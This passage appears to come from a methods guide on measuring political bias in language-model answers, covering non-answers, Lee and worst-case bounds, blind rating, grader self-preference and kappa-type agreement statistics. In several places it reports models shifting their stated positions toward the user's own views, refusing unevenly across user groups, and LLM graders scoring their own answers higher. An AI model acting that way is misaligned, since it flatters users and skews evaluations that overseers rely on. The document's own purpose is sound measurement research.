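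Even that comparison is unreliable, because Grok 3 took a position only twice with strongly conservative users. The average changed most clearly with strongly liberal users, falling from 9.2 to 4.4. Researchers who drop non-answers should therefore compare similar sets of answers before interpreting a change in the overall average.

### How much could the missing scores matter?

Bounds can also show whether a difference between two groups depends on the non-answers. Suppose the earlier 100 answers went to liberal users and another 100 went to conservative users. Of the second 100, 20 take a position, with an average score of 3. If we drop the non-answers, the gap between the groups is 7.6 − 3 = 4.6 points.

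**Worst-case bounds** allow the missing scores to take any value. The liberal average could then be anywhere from 2.28 to 9.28, and the conservative average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.6. The gap could be anywhere from 2.28 − 8.6 = −6.32 to 9.28 − 0.6 = 8.68, so we can't tell which group received the more favorable answers.

**Lee bounds**, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they add an assumption. In this example, the assumption is that whenever the model would take a position with a conservative user, it would also do so if the user were liberal. The liberal group then contains extra positions that have no counterpart in the conservative group. We don't know which ones they are, so we remove the highest scores and then the lowest:

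1. The liberal group has 30 positions and the conservative group has 20, so 10 of the 30 are extra.
2. Remove the 10 highest liberal scores. That leaves 14 nines and 6 twos, which average 6.9. The gap is 6.9 − 3 = 3.9.
3. Put them back and remove the 10 lowest. That leaves 20 nines, and the gap is 9 − 3 = 6.

The gap is therefore between 3.9 and 6 for conversations in which the model would take a position with either user. Lee bounds don't cover conversations in which it would take a position with only one user or with neither.

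Timoneda applied both methods to the gap between the two most extreme kinds of user. If a method's range is entirely above zero, the system still moves towards the user's side under that method's assumptions.

| Topic and system | Lee bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion: GPT-5.5 | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Abortion: DeepSeek | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Abortion: Grok 4.3 | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
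| Abortion: Mistral | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Abortion: Claude | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Catalonia: GPT-5.5 | 4.14 to 4.16 | 4.10 to 4.17 |
| Catalonia: DeepSeek | 8.03 to 8.14 | 2.46 to 8.64 |
| Catalonia: Mistral | 4.10 to 4.71 | −7.01 to 8.87 |
| Catalonia: Grok 4.3 | −0.93 to 1.43 | −5.09 to 8.84 |

Seven of the nine gaps hold under the Lee bounds, although Mistral's on abortion only barely holds once sampling error is included. Three hold even in the worst case: GPT-5.5's on both topics and DeepSeek's on Catalonia. Claude's gap on abortion and Grok's on Catalonia fail both tests. Each of these two models took positions far more often with one group than the other, so the Lee method removes 86% and 91% of the larger group's scores. Their results reliably show a difference in which users got an answer, but not in what the answer was.

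The Lee results assume that changing the kind of user affects whether a system takes a position in the same direction in every conversation. Nobody can check this directly, because each conversation has only one kind of user. Timoneda points out that the systems took positions more often with one group. This fits the assumption, but we would see the same pattern if the effect were reversed in some conversations. The Lee bounds were also not part of the preregistered plan.

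The worst case is deliberately extreme, assuming, for example, that every refusal to a conservative user would have scored 10 and every refusal to a liberal user 0. It is also unclear whether a language model that takes no position has an unstated score. A finding that fails the worst-case test may still be true, but it depends on what researchers assume about the non-answers.

### How reliable are the refusal labels?

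These results depend on telling refusals apart from answers that take a position. The two graders gave the same label to 93.9% of the answers, and their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.885. Their stance scores had a correlation of 0.92. Because both graders were also among the systems being tested, Timoneda repeated the analysis with each grader alone. The main findings kept their direction and statistical significance, except for one result on gun control.

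The main analysis leaves out the 6.1% of answers that the graders labeled differently. That is a small share of all answers, but the excluded answers are more significant relative to the number that took a position. Among Claude's replies on abortion to users who had revealed a view, the graders disagreed about 32, and only 65 counted as taking a position. For Mistral, the figures were 58 and 135.

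Leaving out disputed answers can also distort the refusal rate. When users who had revealed nothing asked about pineapple on pizza, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 90% among the answers on which both graders agreed. It was 18% using GPT-5.5's grades alone. The graders often disagreed about whether a joking reply expressed a view, and dropping those replies left mostly clear refusals. Timoneda bases no claim on this figure, but the difference shows why researchers should also report results that include disputed answers.

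The human check is weaker than the agreement between graders. A single coder, Timoneda, scored 700 pilot answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model. The graders excluded 555 of these as refusals or disputed cases, which left 145 for comparing stance scores. The graders' average was within one point of the coder's score for 78% of those 145 answers, and the correlation was 0.74. The pilot model never argued for restricting abortion, so the check did not cover the lower half of the scale. The coder gave only stance scores, not the three labels, so the check did not directly test how well the graders identified refusals.

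### Asking again

Researchers can resubmit the same prompt or press the model for an answer. Pressing often works. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its first replies to users who had revealed a view, 95% after one press and 97% after two. But the effect differs between users. After the second press about abortion, Grok 3 took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 4% of strongly conservative ones, so the extra answers worsened the imbalance between the groups.

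Pressing can also produce answers that are harder to score. By the second press about Nazism, 85% of replies were five words or fewer, and most of those were just "Yes". The question was whether Nazism was evil, so "Yes" was a full condemnation. But the graders saw only the reply, and in many cases one scored it 5 and the other 0. Timoneda corrected this with a rule that scored short replies in context. Showing graders the question would have avoided much of the problem.

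Resubmitting an identical prompt doesn't pressure a model to answer, but it can make the model look more willing to answer than it is. One part of *Framing the Narrative* placed a short description of the user before a survey question. If the model refused or gave no usable rating, the researchers resubmitted the prompt up to five times and excluded it only if all six attempts failed. If a model answers a prompt 10% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in six attempts is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Researchers who retry should report the refusal rate from the first attempt, as this study does.

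For Claude Haiku 5.5, that rate was 17.9%, and it was higher when the description called the user conservative (25.5%) than liberal (16.2%). The researchers wanted to know how much a user's stated ideology changed the model's position. They compared several treatments of the non-answers, using a five-point scale:

| Treatment for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gap between liberal and conservative users |
|---|---|
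| Drop prompts that failed all six attempts | 0.615 |
| Keep only cases with an answer for both kinds of user | 0.579 |
| Score the remaining non-answers as neutral | 0.551 |
| Use only the answers obtained by retrying | 0.472 |
| Worst-case bounds | −0.045 to 1.146 |

Every treatment except the worst case gives a clear gap in the same direction. Neutral scoring has far less effect here than it did for the systems that refused most abortion questions, because only about 12% of Haiku's answers were still missing after the retries. The gap in the answers obtained by retrying is about a quarter smaller than the overall gap. This suggests that the prompts Haiku first refused differ somewhat from those it answered at once, which is a reason to be careful about dropping the prompts it never answered.

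Even with retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of these prompts. Most of the failures were overviews of the issue that gave no rating, like answer D. Failures were more common for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). Keeping only matched cases reduced the gap from 1.06 to 0.90, so the researchers left Gemini out of this part of the study.

### What dropping leaves out

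Dropping non-answers works best when they are rare and unrelated to what the study compares. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested whether the way researchers write prompts affects a model's measured political lean. Some prompts came from fill-in templates, and a language model wrote the others. The averages excluded refusals, which made up 5% of responses to the templated prompts and 2% of responses to the model-written ones. Even at 5%, scoring every refusal −2 would give an overall average only 0.2 points lower than scoring every refusal +2, the other end of the scale.

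But that study dropped only refusals like E. It kept neutral or ambivalent answers and scored them at the midpoint, so the middle score covers several kinds of answer, as in the Swedish study. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's averages were 0.48 points from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. The model-written prompts may have led it to express milder positions or to take no position more often.

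Some studies drop whole questions or models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey to study how language models' values align with people's, excluded any question that at least one model refused completely. One excluded question asked where respondents stood between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People also declined to answer these two questions most often (14.9% and 13.2%), so the exclusions removed some of the most sensitive topics.

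*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) left models out of its charts if they declined to estimate the popularity of candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or gave answers in an unusable form. The paper cautions that the remaining models may be unusually willing to make confident forecasts.

Reporting non-answers separately avoids some of these problems, but a single refusal rate isn't always enough. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares responses to paired prompts about international conflicts. It recalculates its bias index using only pairs in which neither response refuses or rejects the premise, and separately reports how often the model refuses just one prompt of a pair. Qwen3.5-397B refused about half as many prompts outright as GPT-OSS-120B (10.6% compared with 21.1%), but it was less even-handed in its refusals, refusing only one side in 12.2% of pairs, compared with 3.8% for GPT-OSS.

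### Does the midpoint match what readers see?

The best argument for the midpoint is that a reader may experience a balanced answer as neutral, whatever the model's reason for giving it. The human check somewhat supports this. Of the 555 pilot answers that the graders excluded, Timoneda had given 347 a score of 5, 203 a 6 and 5 a 7. The average is 5.4, so a researcher who scored them all at 5 would have been fairly close. But these are one person's scores for one model's answers on one topic. A better test would be to ask ordinary readers what they took from such answers.

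Answers C and D show the limits of the argument. A reader might reasonably call D neutral, since it gives one point for each side, but C recommends a specific policy. If both get a 5, a model that advises a compromise can get the same average as one that offers no advice. The argument is even weaker for E, which makes no point for either side.

A neutral last answer can also follow a one-sided conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the graders score the replies about abortion that users received before asking the main question, with 5 meaning that a reply didn't lean either way. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final statement of their views averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek then refused to answer most of their direct questions. Scoring those refusals at 5 would describe them fairly well, but not the whole conversation.

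Raters may also use the midpoint without being told to. In the human check for *Framing the Narrative*, three people rated 200 free-text answers, and one used the middle of the scale more than the others. The researchers suspect that this rater chose neutral by default when an answer hedged or took no clear position. A separate label for non-answers would have made that choice visible.

Separate labels for verdict and lean, which suit long answers, also help here. A 5 for answer D's lean then means only that the text favors neither side, and the engagement label still shows that the model took no position.

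## How should blind, independent rating be set up?

*Blind rating* hides which model or experimental condition produced an answer, which prevents raters' expectations about the source from affecting the score. For example, a rater who knows that answer B, the hedged yes, came from Grok, and expects Grok to be opinionated, will probably count it as a yes. If the same words had come from Claude and the rater expected Claude to be cautious, the rater might treat "the evidence is mixed" as the main point and choose "non-committal".

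*Independent rating* means raters don't see or discuss one another's labels before recording their own. Suppose two raters working separately would agree on 70 of 100 answers. If the second rater can see the first one's labels and adopts them for half of the other 30, they will agree on 85. Neither rater has become more accurate, but the codebook now looks clearer than it is, and some of the first rater's mistakes are counted twice.

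A study needs rating to be both blind and independent. If raters know an answer came from Grok, they may share an expectation about it and make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other. Hiding which model wrote the answer doesn't stop raters from copying each other.

### A basic procedure

1. Give each answer a random code, and keep the list that links codes to models and conditions where raters can't open it. Remove model names from filenames, column headings and the answers themselves, for example by changing "As Claude, I" to "As [model], I". Leave the rest of the wording alone, because a disclaimer can affect the label.
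2. Mix the answers from all models and conditions, and shuffle them separately for each rater. Raters may become stricter as they go, and without shuffling the last model in the pile would get the strictest labels.
3. Hide the other raters' labels, any automated labels and any early results.
4. Have all raters label a shared random sample. With 1,000 answers and two raters, both could label the same 200 and split the other 800 at random, so that each labels 600. Don't tell them which answers are shared, or they may take more care with those.
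5. Save every label before anyone discusses it, and keep these originals even if the discussion changes the final label. Agreement figures should come from the originals.

Raters should also not know what result the researchers expect. In *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021) include the study's purpose among the things researchers can hide from the people assessing results. A small team may need to find a rater who did not help write the hypotheses.

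The published report should state who was blind to what. Monaghan and colleagues describe a survey in which medical researchers gave 15 different meanings for "double-blind". The review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials with assessor-rated measures reported blinding, but five did not explain how they had maintained it. In a study of language models, "the ratings were blind" is just as vague, since it could mean that someone deleted a column of model names and did nothing else.

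### What raters can still guess

Raters usually need to see the question, but the prompt may also reveal the experimental condition. If a user mentions being conservative and then asks about abortion, researchers can show raters only the question, but they can't easily hide the same information in a reply that begins "Given your conservative values". It helps to count such replies and check whether the result changes without them.

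A model's style is even harder to hide. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. A simple classifier identified the model from these choices alone 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Free text also shows similar content preferences, along with recognizable phrases, lengths and formatting.

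Researchers could ask another model to rewrite every answer in the same style, but this might remove the hedges that raters are supposed to score. Monaghan and colleagues accept new blinding methods only if they don't impair the assessment, and rewriting probably would impair it when the answers are opinions. They also describe blinding as a matter of degree, so hiding the models' names is still useful even if the style of an answer might identify its model.

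Asking raters afterwards to guess the model won't show clearly whether the blinding worked. A rater who thinks of Grok as right-wing will guess Grok for right-wing answers, and may often be correct even if only the stance identified the model. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because people's guesses about who received a treatment partly reflect their hunches about whether it works. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials no longer recommend such tests.

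### Does blinding change results? Evidence from medicine

Many medical trials depend on someone judging an outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective.

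They compared the assessors' results using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. If the outcome is a failure, such as an unhealed wound, an odds ratio of 0.5 means treatment halves the odds of failure. On average, the non-blinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.5, non-blinded assessors would typically find 0.32, which makes the treatment look better.

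In a typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. It arose mainly because non-blinded assessors were more lenient with treated patients than with controls. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients, but only 18% fewer among controls.

The same thing could easily happen with AI answers. Suppose two models each take a position in 10 of 100 answers, and a rater who knows which model wrote each answer mistakenly counts three of the first model's hedged answers as positions. The first model's odds of taking a position now look about a third higher than the second's, although the rater labeled 197 of the 200 answers correctly. High agreement with a blind rater therefore doesn't rule out this bias. In the medical trials with data on agreement, blinded and non-blinded assessors gave the same verdict for a median of 78% of patients.

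Other reviews have less consistent results. Page, Higgins and colleagues combined four earlier studies and found almost no average effect of blinding assessors, although these studies mixed subjective and objective outcomes (*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, 2016). Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues looked specifically at subjective outcomes and also found little effect (*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, 2020). Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues reviewed 47 studies and cautiously concluded that non-blinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits (*The impact of blinding on trial results*, 2023).

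In this table, a ratio below 1 means that treatments looked better without blinding.

| Review | What it compared | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | The same patients, 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Page and colleagues | Different trials, four studies combined | 1.01 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, 397 in all | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
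| Pitre and colleagues | The same patients, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, 1,579 in all | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, adjusted for other differences, 397 in all | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

The rows contain less separate evidence than their number suggests. The adjusted estimate in the last row rests on one study, whose 397 trials match those of Moustgaard and colleagues. Page and colleagues also report 0.64 for subjective outcomes alone, but that figure comes from a single study and is identical to the result in the first row.

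The design of the studies explains some of the disagreement. When two assessors judge the same patients, differences between patients can't explain why the results differ. But one assessor might examine a patient in person while the other looks at a photograph, so the comparison is still imperfect. Few trials use two kinds of assessor, so those that do may also be unusual.

Moustgaard and colleagues instead compared blinded trials with separate, non-blinded trials of similar treatments. These trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, non-blinded trials may be closer to everyday practice, where patients follow a treatment less strictly and benefit less. That would make treatments look worse in non-blinded trials and could cancel out the assessors' optimism. Mistakes about which trials were blinded would also shrink the difference. The method leaves out topics on which every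 trial was blinded, perhaps because researchers considered blinding essential there.

Design can't be the whole explanation, since Pitre and colleagues found similar effects with both methods before adjustment (0.86 and 0.82), though they had low confidence in the second figure. The result from Moustgaard and colleagues is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

An average near 1 can also hide biases in opposite directions. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concluded that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. This seems especially relevant to language models, because medical assessors often hope that a new treatment works, whereas one rater may distrust Grok and another ChatGPT.

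Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding where it is feasible. Blinding text usually requires little more than replacing names with codes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against blinding only a small sample to check the rest, because a small sample has too little data to detect the bias reliably. If raters can label some answers blind, they should label all of them that way.

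### What names do to automated graders

An automated grader's scores can also change with the name attached to an answer. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models judge 30 short blog posts that the same three models had written. The researchers showed the posts with no names, the right names or the wrong names. The name "Claude" generally raised a post's scores, and "Gemini" lowered them. When Claude judged the posts, it chose its own as the best 46.7% of the time without names and 60% of the time with the right names. When the researchers labeled Claude's posts "Gemini", that share fell to about 18%.

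That experiment can't separate a grader's preference for its own work from the effect of a brand's reputation. Chae and colleagues avoided brand names by telling graders only that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Each grader saw sets that it had earlier scored about equally without labels. Sets labeled "own" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labeled "other", whether or not the label was true. All ten graders favored the "own" label. In a follow-up with research proposals, that label also raised overall scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

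Even a filename can affect a grader's score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three models rate the writing quality of four texts by Popov from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". Across 10,944 scores, the average effects were mostly 0.2 points or less, and the models did not consistently favor their own model family.

But the effects on some texts were larger than those averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. With only four texts, it's hard to know what caused the reversal. Popov sent the filenames as part of the prompt, so uploading a file could have a different effect, but neutral codes avoid the problem in both cases.

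### Can a grader favor its own answers without seeing names?

The evidence conflicts on whether models favor their own work. In the first part of the study by Chae and colleagues, each of the ten models scored all 300 sets of story ingredients without labels. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Some of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly all the other graders also scored its sets highly.

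After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each grader, graders still scored their own sets 0.18 points higher on average. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed two graders that gave nearly everything the same few scores. They also found no significant average preference in a second analysis, which kept all ten graders and let the preference vary between them. However, the graders differed considerably, so some may still have favored their own sets.

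Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a clear preference in medicine even though they hid the names. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared how different graders ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own model

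If a model ranks its own answer third and the other graders rank it fifth on average, the model's self-preference is two positions. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions, with an average of 1.22.

A simple count of wins would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other graders also ranked those answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, but that was still higher than the other graders placed them.

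The most obvious difference between the two studies is that graders read full medical answers in one and sets of ready-made sentences, which carry no writing style, in the other. Ansari and colleagues suspect that graders respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. A model may also grade using the same assumptions about what good medical advice should include that shaped its own answer. Some of those assumptions could be right, and the doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so we can't yet tell how much of the preference is error.

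The scoring methods also differed. A strict ranking turns even a tiny preference into a difference of at least one position, while scores from 1 to 7 allow ties. The scoring method probably isn't the full explanation, because Ansari and colleagues also found self-preference in scores for simulated consultations, after adjusting for how each grader used the scale.

The studies also found different effects from revealing who wrote an answer. In the medical study, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. The results may differ because a grader might not connect a product name with itself, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous.

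Hiding names is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Graders that are not among the target models are safer. If that isn't possible, researchers should report each grader's results separately, as Timoneda did. Choosing a different model from the same company may not help. In the medical study, graders favored the two answers from their own company by an average of 1.27 positions, although that figure includes each grader's own answer.

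All four experiments scored quality or creativity, not stance. A grader that gives its own answers higher scores could still label their political positions correctly. But it might classify its own usual way of hedging as neutral, which would affect the labels for answers like B and D.

### A worked example: the Princeton audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, used blind grading to test whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations changes its answers about elections. Just before the 2026 US midterms, 160 users asked the same questions in their own accounts. Each user sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

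Two graders from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They saw the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so the researchers needed two answers from each setting. They measured the average gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between answers with the same setting. If the scores are −2 and −1 with memory, and 0 and 1 without it, the four gaps between the settings are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The gap within each setting is 1, so the estimated effect of memory is 2 − 1 = 1 point.

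The actual effect was much smaller, roughly 0.1 points. Answers with memory also moved slightly towards the user's own party. These results are preliminary. Blinding is especially important for such a small effect, because a grader biased towards finding slant in answers with memory could produce a similar effect by changing an occasional score by one point.

Using an OpenAI model as a grader is less risky here than in a comparison between companies, because all four answers came from ChatGPT and a general preference for OpenAI's answers should largely cancel out. Adding an Anthropic grader lets the researchers check whether the result depends on one company's model.

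The blinding may still have been incomplete. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that answers with memory had a different structure. Participants could hide personal details before sharing their answers, which probably removed some clues, but a grader might still have noticed that the four answers formed two pairs. If the grader exaggerated the difference between the pairs, memory's effect would look larger than it was. Grading each answer separately would be a useful check.

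### Should raters see answers side by side?

Showing a rater the answers together makes small differences easier to detect. The rater applies the same standard to all of them, so it matters less whether that standard is strict or lenient. This suits the Princeton audit, where the question was how the answers differed from one another.

The main drawback is that each score depends on the other answers shown. Answer B, the hedged yes, looks weak next to A's plain yes but firm next to D, which takes no position. B's score may therefore differ from one comparison to another.

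Choosing a winner can also exaggerate small differences. If two answers score 8.1 and 8.0, raising the second by 0.2 reverses the choice. When Saraf and colleagues changed the names on blog posts, the share of "best post" votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but quality scores moved by no more than 12. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if small changes in score decided close contests.

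Long rankings can also be unstable. Ansari and colleagues had graders rank the same eight answers with and without a list of criteria. Any two answers were in the same order in both rankings 91.5% of the time, but all eight were in the same order only 16.1% of the time.

In most opinion studies, raters should label engagement and stance one answer at a time, because the codebook should define those labels without reference to other answers. If researchers are looking for a small difference between conditions, raters can compare answers side by side in a second round, after saving their first labels.

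### Should raters see a suggested label?

Researchers can try to save time by having a model suggest a label for a person to accept or correct. But the person's label is then no longer independent of the model's, which is a serious problem if the researchers also want to use the person's label to check the model.

Suppose an automated grader mislabels 20 of 100 answers, and a person who rated them without seeing its labels would catch every mistake. The two would agree on 80 answers. If seeing the grader's labels led the person to accept half of the mistakes, they would agree on 90, and the grader's apparent error rate would fall from 20% to 10% even though its labels hadn't changed.

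Hróbjartsson and colleagues guarded against a similar risk in their review of medical trials. They excluded trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors could see each other's results, and trials in which a blinded committee reviewed the decisions of non-blinded doctors, partly because such committees often know the earlier verdict. Their results therefore measure how knowing the treatment affects assessors, not how much assessors move towards a label they have already seen.

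Researchers can measure that drift in their own project by showing suggestions for a random half of a test sample and making some of them deliberately wrong. If raters choose the wrong label 10% of the time without these wrong suggestions and 40% of the time with them, the suggestions have added 30 percentage points of error. The test should include plenty of hedged and non-committal answers, since people may rely on suggestions most when they are unsure.

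Model suggestions are safer to use if raters save their own label first, then see the model's and record any change separately. This saves little time but can catch careless mistakes. To check the model's grading, researchers should use only the labels that raters saved before seeing its suggestions.

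## How is agreement between raters measured, and what does a given figure mean?

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of answers to which both raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters can agree often without judging the answers the same way. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example with invented data. One observer says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases, and another says "no" to all 100. They agree on 80 cases, although the second observer could have labeled the cases without looking at any of them.

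The same thing can happen when a target model rarely takes a position. A rater who labels every answer "no position" will agree with a careful rater most of the time.

### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* corrects percent agreement for chance. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as taking a position or not:

| | Rater 2: position | Rater 2: no position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: position | 2 | 4 | 6 |
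| Rater 1: no position | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each rater used the same number of each label but handed them out at random. Both would say "no position" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and "position" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so they would agree on 88.72%. Then

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

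= (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29

The raters agreed 3.28 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 11.28 points, which gives a kappa of 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose instead that the target model takes a position about half the time. Both raters say "position" for 46 answers and "no position" for another 46, and they again disagree on 8, 4 in each direction. They still agree on 92%, but chance agreement is now 50%, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

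### The kappa paradox

High agreement can come with a low kappa when one label dominates. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and researchers now call it the *kappa paradox*. Two alternatives avoid the drop by using kappa's formula with a different number in place of chance agreement.

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) sets the agreement expected by chance to 1 divided by the number of categories. With two categories that is 0.5, so PABAK is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84 in both examples.

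The statistician Kilem Gwet presents his coefficient *AC1* as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa in the handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. With two categories, its chance term is 2*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average share of answers that the raters gave one of the labels. In the first example, the chance term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some answers, choosing either label with equal probability, and he takes a lopsided split between the labels as a sign that they guessed little.

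| | Few positions | Half positions |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "position" | 33% | 92% |
| Agreement on "no position" | 96% | 92% |

The last two rows show *per-category agreement*, the share of both raters' uses of a label where the other rater gave the same answer that label. In the first example, each rater used "position" 6 times, for 12 uses in total. They matched on 2 answers, which account for 4 of those uses, so agreement on that label is 4 / 12, or 33%.

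People who prefer AC1 or PABAK argue that kappa is misleading here because it penalizes raters for how the target model behaves. Bland's notes contain a formula that supports them. Suppose a share *p* of the answers really take a position, and each rater is right with probability *q* about either kind of answer. If the raters' mistakes are independent,

kappa = *p*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

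Two raters who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of answers, whether half the answers take a position or only 5% do. But their kappa is 0.81 in the first case and only 0.45 in the second. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this paradox of high agreement with low kappa becomes evident once the more common label's share exceeds about 60%.

If one rater uses a single label throughout, kappa can't rise above 0. This happened on some tasks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where annotators checked an automated system's output and judged nearly all of it correct. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which two raters agreed in all 14 cases. Perfect agreement normally gives a kappa of 1, but if both raters used the same single label throughout, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa should be reported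 as undefined.

Defenders of kappa reply that the low figure correctly reflects how unreliable the rare label is. When 5% of answers take a position and raters are 95% accurate, half of the answers that a rater labels "position" don't take one. In the first table above, at least one rater chose "position" for 10 answers, but both chose it for only 2 of them. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement on such answers could be from about 6% to 51%.

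Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, also object to how AC1 corrects for chance. When both raters use the labels equally often, its chance term is the rate at which they would *disagree* if they labeled at random. As labels become more lopsided, random labeling produces more agreement, yet AC1 is higher for the same percentage agreement. If the raters in the first table had assigned their labels at random, AC1 would have been about 0.87, barely below their actual score of 0.91.

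PABAK has a similar weakness, and it also depends on how many categories the codebook lists. If the codebook had listed five engagement labels and the raters in the first table had still used only two, their PABAK would have risen from 0.84 to 0.90, even though their ratings were the same.

The best choice depends on which result the researchers want to report. Both raters in the first table would report that the model took a position in 6% of its answers, so the researchers can safely say that it seldom does. But if they dropped the non-answers and averaged the stance of the rest, each rater's average would come from 6 answers, and only 2 of those answers would be in both averages.

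*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether automated graders prefer answers that display sources. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of answers were otherwise equivalent, and one label accounted for most of their judgments. They agreed on 92% of the pairs. The paper reports a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918, but leaves out kappa because it can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the others.

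Both annotators called 183 pairs equivalent, so they agreed on some other label only once. If all 16 disagreements were between "equivalent" and another label, kappa would be at most about 0.1. Such a low kappa is acceptable here because the experiment needed equivalent pairs, and agreement on that label was about 96%. The same ratings would be almost useless for identifying pairs that differed.

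In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%, which gave an AC1 of 0.894 and a kappa of −0.011. Kappa was near zero because the raters rejected almost entirely different items, and the paper does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. The dataset sensibly includes only items that both raters approved, but the small overlap in their rejections suggests that they either missed many problems or rejected many good items.

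### AdversaBench: 87% agreement, kappa near zero

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) shows how the paradox affects automated graders. The study used 45 tasks in reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. Other models rewrote each task until a small target model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed it, up to a limit of five rewrites. Three graders marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and a fourth model decided when they disagreed.

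| Graders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B | 87% | −0.053 |
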